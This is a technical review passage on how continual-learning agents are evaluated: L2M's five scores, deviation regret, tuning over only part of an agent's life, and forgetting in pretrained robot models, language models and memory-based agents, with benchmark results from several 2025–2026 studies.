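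Researchers can also leave the scores separate. *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026) separately reports the average height of the learning curve during training on each task and the change in performance from then until the end of the sequence. It notes that an average change of zero doesn't show that the agent retained every task. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, cites a benchmark on which plain sequential fine-tuning gave better forward transfer but weaker retention than methods designed for lifelong learning. A combined score would hide this difference, and the methods' ranking would depend on its weights.

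### Five scores from the L2M programme

DARPA, the US military's research agency, started its Lifelong Learning Machines programme (L2M) in 2018. Five teams built systems for different settings: robots searching homes, drones, simulated driving, open-world exploration and the strategy game StarCraft II. The evaluators needed scores that would work for all of them. Alexander New and colleagues set out these scores in *Lifelong Learning Metrics* (2022). Baker, New and colleagues applied them to the teams' systems in *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023). They had found early on that one number would not be enough.

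| Score | What it compares | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | Later scores on a task, minus the score when the system first learned it | 0 |
| Forward transfer | Score on a task the system has not yet trained on, after learning another task, divided by the score before | 1 |
| Backward transfer | The same ratio for a task the system has already learned | 1 |
| Relative performance | Performance over all training on a task, against a system that learned only that task | 1 |
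| Sample efficiency | The level a system reaches and how fast, against a system that learned only that task | 1 |

A system demonstrates lifelong learning on a score if it beats the pass mark. The programme did not set relative weights for the five scores. Baker and colleagues found relative performance to be the most robust score. It is also the closest to lifetime reward, because a system that has forgotten a task scores low when it starts training on that task again, and those low scores count.

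Baker and colleagues tested 18 system configurations. Thirteen passed on forward transfer but only three on performance maintenance. They attribute this gap to the stability-plasticity dilemma, but their data give little support for that. The correlation between the two scores was 0.06, so systems that retained more did not tend to transfer less. The pass marks probably explain more of the gap, because a system must on average lose nothing to pass on maintenance but needs only some improvement, on tasks that may closely resemble those it has learned, to pass on forward transfer. The StarCraft team expected high forward transfer even from a system with no special ability for lifelong learning, because most of its tasks were so similar. The correlation between maintenance and sample efficiency was -0.25, which is weak but suggests some conflict between remembering and learning quickly.

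The household-robot team used the scores to choose between two image classifiers. One learned much faster (3.40 against 1.61 on sample efficiency) but forgot far more (-20.81 against -0.44 on maintenance). The team developed the one that forgot less. The scores showed how much learning speed the team would give up, but the team had to decide that retention mattered more.

The driving team tested its system on two schedules with the same total experience. The *condensed* schedule gave each version of a task one long block of training, while the *dispersed* schedule split that training into three roughly equal blocks with other tasks in between. Four of the five average scores were lower on the dispersed schedule, but only the drop in relative performance, from 2.49 to 1.85, was clearly more than chance.

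The team suspected that the short blocks ended before its system had mastered a task, so the system was protecting half-learned skills. It cut one protective penalty to a tenth of its strength and ran 15 dispersed lifetimes again. Relative performance rose from 1.57 to 2.07, and sample efficiency fell from 7.07 to 3.23. Average maintenance rose from -2.73 to 0.26, a change just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Weaker protection may have improved retention by letting the system finish learning a skill when the task came back. The best setting can depend on the schedule, even when the tasks are identical.

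L2M also tried to measure how quickly a system recovers when a forgotten task returns. The evaluators counted the training each system needed to get back to its previous level, then fitted a line to see whether that amount fell over the system's life. The measure didn't work because some systems never got back to their old level, and rewards varied so much that it was hard to tell when others had. This left the programme without a direct score for how much training relearning takes, which a designer needs to know to decide whether an agent can be allowed to forget.

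### When is a task worth protecting?

The following rule is an illustration, not an established metric. Suppose an agent can protect an old task, but doing so makes it slightly worse at each later one. Let *n* be the number of times the designer expects the old task to return and *L* the reward the agent would lose at each return if it had forgotten the task. Let *m* be the number of later tasks and *c* the reward that protection costs on each. An agent that forgets expects to lose *nL*, and an agent that protects the task loses *mc*. Protection pays if

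$$n \times L > m \times c$$

This is the same comparison as for the coolant leaks, but in totals instead of reward per step. Suppose the agent expects a task to return 3 times and would lose 10 each time if it had forgotten the task, while protecting the task would reduce its reward by 2 on each of 20 later tasks. Protection prevents a loss of 30 but causes a loss of 40, so the agent should not protect the task. If failing at each return also does damage worth 50, protection prevents a loss of 180 and still causes a loss of 40. Even a single return with a 70% chance would then justify protection, since 0.7 × 60 is 42.

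Quick relearning reduces *L*. If the agent could relearn the task in half the time and lost only 5 at each harmless return, the task would have to come back more than eight times to be worth protecting. Transfer can make *c* negative, if the old skill helps later tasks more than protecting it hinders them. The skill is then worth keeping even if the old task never returns.

The actual number of returns can also differ widely from the expected number. Three expected returns might mean an even chance of none or six. If the task never returns, protecting it loses 40 and saves nothing. If it returns six times, protection loses the same 40 but saves 60. A benchmark with one fixed schedule would show only one of these results, so either decision could look obviously right, depending on the schedule.

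The rule is a simplification that treats protection as completely effective and as equally harmful to the learning of every later task. In a network with little spare capacity, protecting a tenth task may hinder later learning much more than protecting the first.

### Judging an agent by the situations it meets

The protection rule adds up expected rewards, as most of reinforcement learning does. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this standard is a poor fit for agents that never stop learning. They identify four habits that the field has inherited from problems with a final solution:

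1. Researchers model the world as a *Markov decision process*, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. They usually also assume that the agent can get back to any state it has left.
2. They treat the goal of learning as a finished product, such as an optimal policy.
3. They judge the agent by its expected sum of rewards.
4. They test it in episodes, with a reset after each one.

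Each habit supports the others. Seeking an optimal policy requires an environment where one exists and can be learned, and a test with resets provides that. But an agent that had found a permanently optimal policy could stop learning. An agent in the real world also can't restart to collect the repeated samples needed to estimate its expected reward.

Average reward per step avoids restarts. But if an agent can't get back from every situation, a high average may reflect only where it happened to end up, as Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) point out in an expanded version with the same title. In their example, an agent's first action decides the rest of its life. Going left leads to endless games of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, and going right leads to endless games of Go against a strong but imperfect player. An agent that always goes left will earn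 more than one that goes right and gradually learns to win most of its games, although neither was told which way to go.

Both versions of the paper replace the Markov decision process with a *history process*, in which what happens next can depend on everything that has happened so far. The published version then scores agents by *deviation regret*. A deviation $\phi$ is a systematic change to the agent's policies, such as replacing every one of them with the same fixed policy. Its regret is

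$$\rho_T(\phi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[G_t \mid \phi(\sigma),\, h_{t-1}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[G_t \mid \sigma,\, h_{t-1}\big]\Big)$$

Here $G_t$ is the discounted reward over the next *H* steps, $h_{t-1}$ is the agent's actual history before step *t*, and $\sigma$ is its learning rule, which picks a policy at each step. The first expectation applies the deviation from step *t* onwards, and the second leaves the agent unchanged. If the difference is positive on average, the deviation would have improved the agent's reward *in the situations it actually reached*. An agent adapts well if its regret approaches zero for every deviation in a chosen set.

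Elelimy and colleagues illustrate this with two places. Staying in the first gives a reward of 2 per step, staying in the second gives 1, and moving between them gives -10. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 1/2, so each step of delay halves a reward's value. An agent that always stays in the first place collects a discounted total of 4. After moving to the second, its best option is to stay there for a total of 2, because moving back would give it -8. A comparison with the best possible life would still count the original move as a loss, whereas deviation regret compares the agent only with the best it can do from where it is now. If $\gamma$ were above 11/12, moving back would give a higher total than staying, and an agent that stayed in the second place would have regret.

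Under this measure, forgetting counts against an agent only when the old behaviour would help in its present situation. Elelimy and colleagues tested the idea with PPO on a simulated swimming robot that they never reset. In all ten runs, the agent learned for a while and then failed within 20 million steps. The researchers had saved copies of the network's weights during training, and they estimated how much reward these copies would have earned in the situations where the agents were failing. By these estimates, the best copy almost always did better than the failing agent, so the network could have represented a better policy than the one it was using. Average reward would have shown the decline, but not that a better policy was possible.

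An agent can estimate its regret from its own experience by reweighting its rewards with the same kind of probability ratio that CLEAR uses. Elelimy and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value if the agent always gives every action at least a minimum probability. It may converge very slowly, because the method multiplies together one ratio for each step up to the horizon *H*. If the minimum probability is 0.1 and the horizon is ten steps, a single weight could in principle reach ten billion.

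The paper acknowledges that deviation regret can't fully rank agents. Agents that behave differently end up in different situations, so their regrets measure different things. Leaderboards may still have to use reward. Deviation regret can therefore show whether an agent has lost something it needs now, but not whether a designer should prefer an agent that remembers more or one that learns faster.

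### Tuning an agent on the life it is about to live

Even a good lifetime score can mislead if researchers tuned the agent on the same lifetime. They typically try many combinations of step size, exploration rate and buffer size, run each for the agent's whole life, and report the best. Nobody can do this for an agent that controls a water treatment plant for an unknown number of years.

Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, propose that researchers test each combination of hyperparameters for only the first *k* percent of the agent's life. They then fix the best combination and run a new agent with it from beginning to end.

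They tested this with DQN in a game where a paddle catches falling objects and two entries in the agent's observation swap places every 10,000 steps. The agent ran for 10 million steps, but they tuned it on only the first 100,000, which covered 10 of about 1,000 swaps. Its performance collapsed after the tuning period. The same happened when it balanced a pole on a cart, although that environment never changed. SAC, tuned on the first 1% of an experiment with a simulated four-legged robot, learned to walk faster than with standard settings. When the task switched to running halfway through, its performance dropped and it learned almost nothing more.

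This may be because short tuning tended to favour settings that gave fast learning and little exploration. In the paddle game, it led to a step size of 0.001, ten times the one found by tuning over the agent's whole life. An agent with these settings performs best early and deteriorates later. Performance improved as the tuning period grew.

Several remedies for loss of plasticity helped, but none worked in every environment. Layer normalisation gave the most consistent results on the cart-and-pole task but failed in a grid world where the rewards of some items kept swapping. A penalty for moving away from the network's initial weights worked best in that grid world but worsened the four-legged robot's performance.

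A revised version of the work appeared in 2025 as a position paper, *Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning*. It reports that when researchers tune over the whole lifetime, all the algorithms succeed equally, so researchers can't tell from the results which ones suit continual learning. With restricted tuning, algorithms designed for continual learning did better than standard ones.

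Researchers tune the strength of a retention penalty like EWC's. If they choose it after running the whole stream, they have in effect used information about which tasks return and how often. The agent's score then partly reflects knowledge of the future that no deployed agent would have.

Restricted tuning can introduce the opposite bias, toward too little protection. If no task returns during the tuning period, *n* in the protection rule is zero, and protection can only lower the score unless it helps with new tasks. Even in the grid-world experiment, which used 20% of the agent's life for tuning, the agent saw each set of rewards only once during that period. Designers who tune this way need a period in which some tasks return, or another basis for deciding how much to protect.

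### Is a lifetime score just a reflection of its schedule?

The main objection to scoring agents by lifetime reward is that whoever writes the task schedule can decide the winner. With no change to either agent, the quick learner beats the keeper if each task returns fewer than three times and loses if each returns more than three times. A benchmark designer can therefore favor retention by making tasks return more often, or favor quick adaptation by adding new tasks.

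The objection is correct, but it also applies to equal weighting, where the problem is harder to see. Four of the six tasks and variants in L2M's StarCraft tests involved combat, so an equal average would have made combat two thirds of the score because of how the team built the list. Task order also affects the score, since the tasks that come last have had the least time to be forgotten. *Simple Recipe Works* warns that order strongly influences zero-shot forward transfer, which is why the study also uses tasks from outside the sequence. L2M shuffled the order between lifetimes, which keeps one lucky sequence from deciding the result, but an average over shuffled orders still treats each of them as equally likely in the agent's future.

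Anyone who reports a lifetime score at least has to state the schedule, so readers who expect a different future can see what to dispute. When a designer can credibly forecast the schedule, as with a heating system that faces the same seasons every year, lifetime reward on a matching schedule is the best single score. Otherwise, it is better to test agents on several schedules, including some where old tasks never return and some where they often do, and see where the ranking changes. Skills whose loss could cause serious harm need a separate minimum standard, because a good average doesn't make up for failing at them.

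### What an evaluation should report

Readers can weigh retention against transfer themselves if they know how much an agent loses when it first learns a task and how much it loses each time the task returns. These two losses are enough to show that the keeper and the quick learner tie at three returns. Readers can't get either figure from a final average or a lifetime total.

Relearning costs may also grow with the time since the last visit and with what the agent learned in between, so one return after one gap isn't enough. To make reweighting possible, an evaluation should describe its schedule in full:

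- the order of the tasks, the length of every visit, and the gap before each return;
- which tasks are variants of one another, and whether the agent gets task labels;
- any training before the sequence began, and how much of the sequence the researchers used for tuning;
- the agent's limits on storage, which *Physical AI* recommends matching between methods, and on computation per step;
- the number of runs, and whether the order changed between them.

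It should also publish these results for each task, with their spread across runs:

- the score before any training and after every stage, as in the full table that Luo and colleagues use;
- the learning curve for the first visit and for every return, in units of reward;
- the lowest score between scheduled tests;
- the score of an agent that trained on that task alone, with the same amount of experience;
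- the number and severity of any harmful failures, reported separately from reward so that readers can put their own price on them.

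## Do large pretrained models face the same choice?

Most of the agents described so far learned almost everything from the task sequence. A large pretrained model begins with broad abilities learned from huge collections of text, images or robot recordings. It can often do part of a new task before any further training, and careless training can make it lose far more than one old skill.

Such a model can also learn without changing its weights. A language model working as an agent can save notes, records of past attempts or programs it has written, and read them later. Developers use the term *harness* for the software that gives the model this saved material, its instructions and its tools.

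*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies three assumptions in classical continual learning research: that agents learn in a training stage before deployment, that they store what they learn in their weights, and that they learn by gradient descent on data that someone else supplies or that they collected earlier. Each now has exceptions, since an agent can learn from its own attempts while people are using it and store the result in a file.

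When an agent changes its weights, new learning can still overwrite old learning. An agent can instead save notes to a file without overwriting anything, but an outdated note can mislead it, and a useful one doesn't help if the agent never reads it.

### Robot models that barely forgot

*Simple Recipe Works*, from March 2026, tested *vision-language-action models*, which take a camera image and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. The main model, with 7 billion weights, first trained on some demonstrations so that it sometimes succeeded. It then learned five simulated tasks in turn by trial and error, with no access to earlier tasks or their data. It practised each task for 5,120 or 10,240 episodes, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

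The learning algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with others in the same group. An attempt with reward *R* gets the score

$$\hat A = \frac{R-\mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two attempts out of eight succeed, each success scores about 1.73 and each failure about -0.58. Training makes actions from the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely.

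The researchers combined GRPO with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, to add to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights. At the study's usual rank of 32, *B* and *A* together contain only 256,000.

The table shows results, in percent, for tasks where the robot picks up a bowl from various places and puts it on a plate. Forward transfer here is zero-shot, and the held-out tasks never appeared in training.

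| Method | Final success | Forgetting | Forward transfer | Held-out success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sequence | 56.9 | – | – | 51.5 |
| No protection | 81.2 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 57.1 |
| EWC | 66.1 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 52.6 |
| Rehearsal of expert demonstrations | 80.2 | 0.6 | -2.3 | 49.2 |
| Separate LoRA weights for each task | 79.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 51.5 |
| Joint training | 85.8 | – | – | 51.2 |

The unprotected model forgot almost nothing, so EWC had little forgetting to prevent and mostly held back learning. On two other sets of tasks, the unprotected model's forgetting was 1.0 and -2.4 points, and its final success was within three points of joint training. Its held-out success rose on all three sets, though joint training raised it more on one. The model also forgot little over a sequence of 30 tasks.

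These tasks put little pressure on the model to overwrite anything. Every task ends with a bowl on the plate, the written instruction identifies the task, and the researchers chose tasks the model could already do some of the time. A task unlike those in its earlier training, or one that required a different response to the same instruction, might have caused more forgetting.

The researchers then changed one part of the recipe at a time.

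| Change | Final success | Forgetting | Held-out success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 |
| Supervised training on demonstrations | 29.9 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
| Small network of 12 million weights | 13.1 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
| All weights trained, without LoRA | 7.3 | 40.9 | 0.0 |

The small network's forgetting score greatly understates its losses because the formula only counts those that come after training on a task. The network initially completed the tasks 66.8% of the time, but its zero-shot forward transfer was -63.4 points, so it had lost nearly all of that ability on the later tasks before it began to practise them. Pretrained game-playing agents lost skills in the same way.

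*Simple Recipe Works* explains the effect of size by measuring how far the new task's gradient points in directions that matter for earlier learning:

$$E_F = \frac{\sum_d f_d\,g_d^2}{\sum_d g_d^2}$$

Here $g_d$ is the new task's gradient for weight *d*, and $f_d$ is how sensitive the old tasks are to that weight, scaled so that the largest value is 1. The average was 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one. In a space with billions of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so an update for one task will usually have little effect on another.

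LoRA's benefit doesn't seem to come from low rank alone. At rank 512, LoRA changed the weights in about as many independent directions per layer, on average, as full training did, but its forgetting was only 0.6 points. Full training made much larger changes and concentrated them in some layers, which may be why it destroyed the earlier learning.

### Why reinforcement learning can forget less

In the robot experiment, the model trained with supervised learning forgot far more than the one trained with reinforcement learning. The two models also learned from different data. The supervised model copied 432 demonstrations, while the other made thousands of its own attempts. This difference may be the main reason for the result.

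According to Hou and colleagues, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the amount of forgetting depends on how far training moves a model's behaviour on the new task from its original behaviour. The measure is the same kind of divergence that kickstarting penalises:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}\right]$$

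Here $\pi_0$ is the original policy and $\pi_\theta$ the trained one. A new task usually has many solutions, and reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts tends to find those closest to what the model already does. Supervised training moves the model towards whatever the examples contain, even if the model was very unlikely to produce it before.

Suppose a robot fails to grasp a mug 60% of the time, succeeds with a side grasp 39% of the time, and succeeds with a grasp from above 1% of the time. Two new policies, one that always uses the side grasp and one that always grasps from above, would both succeed every time, but the first has a divergence of 0.94 from the original policy and the second 4.6. A robot that learns from its own attempts will see many more successful side grasps, so it will probably settle on those. If it instead copies a person who always grasps from above, it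 has to move much further from its original behaviour.

This is only a tendency, and it may not be enough to prevent forgetting. In the robot experiments, training with the same reinforcement learning algorithm but without LoRA caused 40.9 points of forgetting. In *From a Prompt to Repertoires*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a language model with 8 billion weights on software tool use, then on financial questions, then on biology. After the biology stage, its scores on the two earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 8.3 points.

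Larger models don't always forget less, either. Hou and colleagues describe experiments by Luo and others in which forgetting during instruction training got worse as language models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion weights, possibly because the larger models had more ability to lose. The robot study compared a much wider range of sizes and used a different kind of training, so the two results needn't conflict.

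Some of the measured loss may also be recoverable. Hou and colleagues cite work by Zheng and others which found that language models' scores dropped partly because the models failed to apply knowledge they still had. Freezing the lowest layers largely prevented this.

### Text can overwrite text

An agent can still forget when what it learns is stored outside its weights. Liu and colleagues also tested GEPA, a method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt after reading feedback on its results. The weights never changed, yet after the biology stage, scores on earlier tasks fell by 11.8 points on average, more than with GRPO. Each revision had to improve results on the current task, but nothing checked whether it removed instructions that an older task needed.

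Their own method, EFRE, keeps a collection of up to 50 prompts, each with a short history of examples that it handles well. It accepts a revised prompt $f'$ only if

$$R(f';\,\text{history}) \ge (1-\epsilon)\,R(f;\,\text{history})$$

where *R* is the score and $\epsilon$ is the largest proportional loss allowed. If the revision fails, EFRE tries to revise another prompt in the collection, then considers adding a new one. A selector picks a prompt for each question without needing a task label. EFRE forgot about 1.6 points and finished with an average of 58.75, which was 7.5 points above GRPO.

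The check is a small retention test within the learning process, and it needs only a short history. When Liu and colleagues compared histories of 20 and 50 examples, the shorter one led to better learning on biology and less forgetting of the earlier tasks.

An agent that only adds notes avoids overwriting old ones but still faces the stability-plasticity dilemma. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), interference occurs when the agent retrieves notes and builds the prompt. An agent that saves everything quickly takes in new facts easily but fills its store with duplicates and contradictions. It may then no longer find the right old fact, even though that fact is still stored.

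### Continual Learning Bench: measuring the value of experience

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether experience helps such agents by running each one with and without memory of earlier problems. The benchmark has 301 problems in six areas: fixing code, finding radio channels, predicting patients' survival, querying a database, playing poker and forecasting furniture sales. Problems in each area share a hidden structure, such as the layout of the code or an opponent's habits, that an agent can discover only through experience.

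The *gain* on a problem is the reward with memory minus the reward of the same system without it. To combine areas with different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{memory}} - \bar r_{\text{no memory}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{no memory}}}$$

This measure has the same form as Continual World's forward transfer. For example, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 22.1 out of 40 on the database questions with memory and 8.2 without. It gained 13.9 of a possible 31.8 points, or 43.6%.

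A weak system can have a high gain because it started low, so the benchmark also reports normalised reward. This uses the same formula, but for every system it uses GPT-5.4's score without memory in place of the system's own. A negative normalised reward means the system did worse with memory than GPT-5.4 did without it.

The table shows six of the 12 systems, with scores in percent. A system with *full context* keeps the whole history in the model's input as long as it fits. Mem0 extracts facts and retrieves the ten that seem most relevant, the notepad holds notes that the model itself revises, and ACE maintains a "playbook" of lessons.

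| System | Model | Normalised reward | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 | $30.4 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | $18.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 23.9 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 20.2 | $18.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 8.6 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2 | $31.5 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for the notepad and ACE, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 and full context produced the same gain. Full context's lead over Claude Code is also uncertain. The 95% margins of error are 3.6 points for full context with Sonnet and 5.7 for Claude Code, and they exclude any chance variation in the runs without memory, which the researchers did only once for each system and area.

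Memory sometimes hurt performance. In poker, Sonnet won 115 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) over 120 hands with a notepad, compared with 317 without any memory of earlier hands. In the survival study, an agent retained information relevant to patient groups that its latest dataset didn't cover, but failed to use it. It decided that 28 of these groups didn't apply and gave them all the same estimate.

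### A database that changes halfway through

In the database questions, an accurate memory can become false. An agent answers 40 questions about product reviews in a database with obscure names and inconsistent formats, and can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of those queries used, and a wrong answer scores 0. An agent that remembers which table holds the electronics reviews can save several queries each time it needs them.

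After question 20, the database changes. Updated prices for electronics appear in a new column, but the old column stays. One table is renamed with the suffix "_legacy" and loses some rows, and a new table replaces it. Dates for musical instruments move into separate year and month columns, and 30% of the original values disappear.

An agent that relies on its notes about prices will get no error message, because its old query will still run and return an outdated price. But erasing all its notes would also be wasteful, since much of what it learned earlier remains correct, so it has to work out which facts have changed.

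Claude Code did best on these questions, followed by Mem0 with a reward of 17.2. Full context with Sonnet scored 15.0. So the systems that summarised or selected their memories did better here than one that kept everything in context. However, these totals don't show how much of the difference arose after the change.

Asawa and colleagues also split each system's gain into two parts. *Stability* is the gain on the first problem after each change of conditions, and *plasticity* is the gain on the rest. The two parts add up to the total gain, but only two of the 40 database questions count towards stability, and the agent has no experience to draw on for the first of these. Stability in this sense also differs from retention, because it measures how well old knowledge helps under new conditions.

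### Streams that reveal a difference

A test needs the right sequence of tasks to show whether memory helps. *AgentCL*, from June 2026, builds streams of tasks in which later ones can reuse solutions, evidence or working methods from earlier ones, and compares them with ordinary streams that don't guarantee reuse. It scores plasticity, stability and generalisation separately, on coding, research and reasoning tasks. Differences between memory designs were barely visible on the ordinary streams and clearer on the streams with planned reuse.

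*AgentCL* also introduces MemProbe, which stores past interactions, insights and skills but filters out unreliable experiences before consolidation. Without this filter, an agent that saves a wrong conclusion may repeat it long after the original mistake.

A stream with planned reuse favours agents that remember, as does any schedule in which tasks often return, so it can't show how much memory helps in an agent's real work.

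### Do newer models do better?

Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still lists the same 12 systems. Its averages differ slightly from the paper's. Claude Code ties with full context for the highest gain, at 24.1%, and with GPT-5.4, Mem0 is ahead of full context. The site includes newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on other benchmarks but not this one, so the leaderboard doesn't show how well the best current models learn from experience.

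Liu and colleagues ran the benchmark's six areas with a somewhat newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna. The average score was 22.2 with full context, 29.5 with GEPA and 36.3 with EFRE. The methods ranked in the same order with the much smaller Qwen3-8B, scoring -3.5, 9.5 and 18.0. These results weaken the case for simply keeping the whole history, since organised prompts did better with both models.

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) tested later models on 120 professional tasks, each with five levels. An agent must pass one level to reach the next, and later levels draw on what it learned earlier. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of levels and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks. Across 17 systems, feedback and a second attempt raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points, but this is not the same as comparing a system with and without memory.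 A strong model could pass many levels through general ability alone.

Results for one model may not hold for another, even when both use the same memory software. *SCLATE* (2026) compared ten models and found that they differed widely in how they used the same harness and memory.

### Can an agent improve twice?

Developers also improve agents by repeatedly changing their harness. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested whether a second round of changes builds on the first. Three automatic optimisers each started with the same GPT-5.5 agent and improved it first on 12 difficult computer tasks, then on those 12 plus 10 new ones, with 200 trial runs per round. GEPA edited only the prompt, and Meta Harness edited the code. RELAI-VCL could edit either, but rejected any change that made the agent worse at tasks it could already do.

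The table shows pass rates in percent. The middle column tests the agent on all 22 tasks before the second round.

| Optimiser | First 12 tasks | All 22, before round two | All 22, after round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| GEPA | 70.8 | 54.5 | 72.7 |
| Meta Harness | 66.6 | 68.2 | 59.1 |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2 | 72.7 | 77.3 |

GEPA's prompt grew from five lines to 103 in the first round and included lessons about individual tasks, which helped on those tasks but not on new ones. Wang and colleagues attribute RELAI-VCL's success to its rule against regressions, which may favour general improvements over shortcuts.

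The evidence for this is thin. Each agent tried each task only twice, so one extra success among the 44 attempts adds 2.3 percentage points, the entire gap between GEPA and the original agent in the middle column. That column also mixes practised tasks with new ones. Without the first 12 tasks, which were the practised ones, the pass rates are 50% for the original agent, 35% for GEPA, 65% for RELAI-VCL and 70% for Meta Harness, which had no rule against regressions. RELAI-VCL's makers ran the study, and the three optimisers differed both in what they could edit and in how they treated old tasks. A fairer test of the rule against regressions would compare RELAI-VCL with and without it.

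### What this changes about retention

For a pretrained model, keeping general ability may matter more than keeping the solution to any one task. Three of the robot training recipes reduced the success rate on held-out tasks from about half to almost zero. Even a designer who cares only about quick adaptation should want to prevent this, because a model needs a good starting point to adapt quickly.

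Even when storage is cheap, an agent must still choose which notes to use, just as it must with saved copies of a network. Hou and colleagues point out that language models use long inputs unevenly and that growing stores fill with outdated entries. They recommend selective forgetting to manage what an agent knows. With external memory, this can mean archiving an entry instead of deleting it.

Some facts in the database expired while others remained useful, which also suggests that keeping or forgetting a whole task are often not the only options. An agent could record when it learned each fact and check the older ones after an unexpected result, though this is harder when knowledge is spread across millions of weights.

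External memory may not fully replace learning in the weights. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) describes external memory as the fast half of a learning system that still needs a slower process to turn experience into lasting knowledge. That process would again risk overwriting what the model already knows.

Continual Learning Bench can't show whether such a process would work, because all 12 systems kept their weights fixed. Their failures came from how they chose, interpreted or applied past experience, so they provide no evidence about catastrophic forgetting or loss of plasticity. The robot study did change weights, but its longest sequence had 30 tasks, while the networks that Dohare and colleagues trained on pairs of images got worse at learning over thousands of tasks. The robot study also tested only whether the robot completed its tasks, so its low forgetting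 doesn't show that a language model would keep refusing harmful requests after further training, which can weaken safety training even when the examples are harmless.
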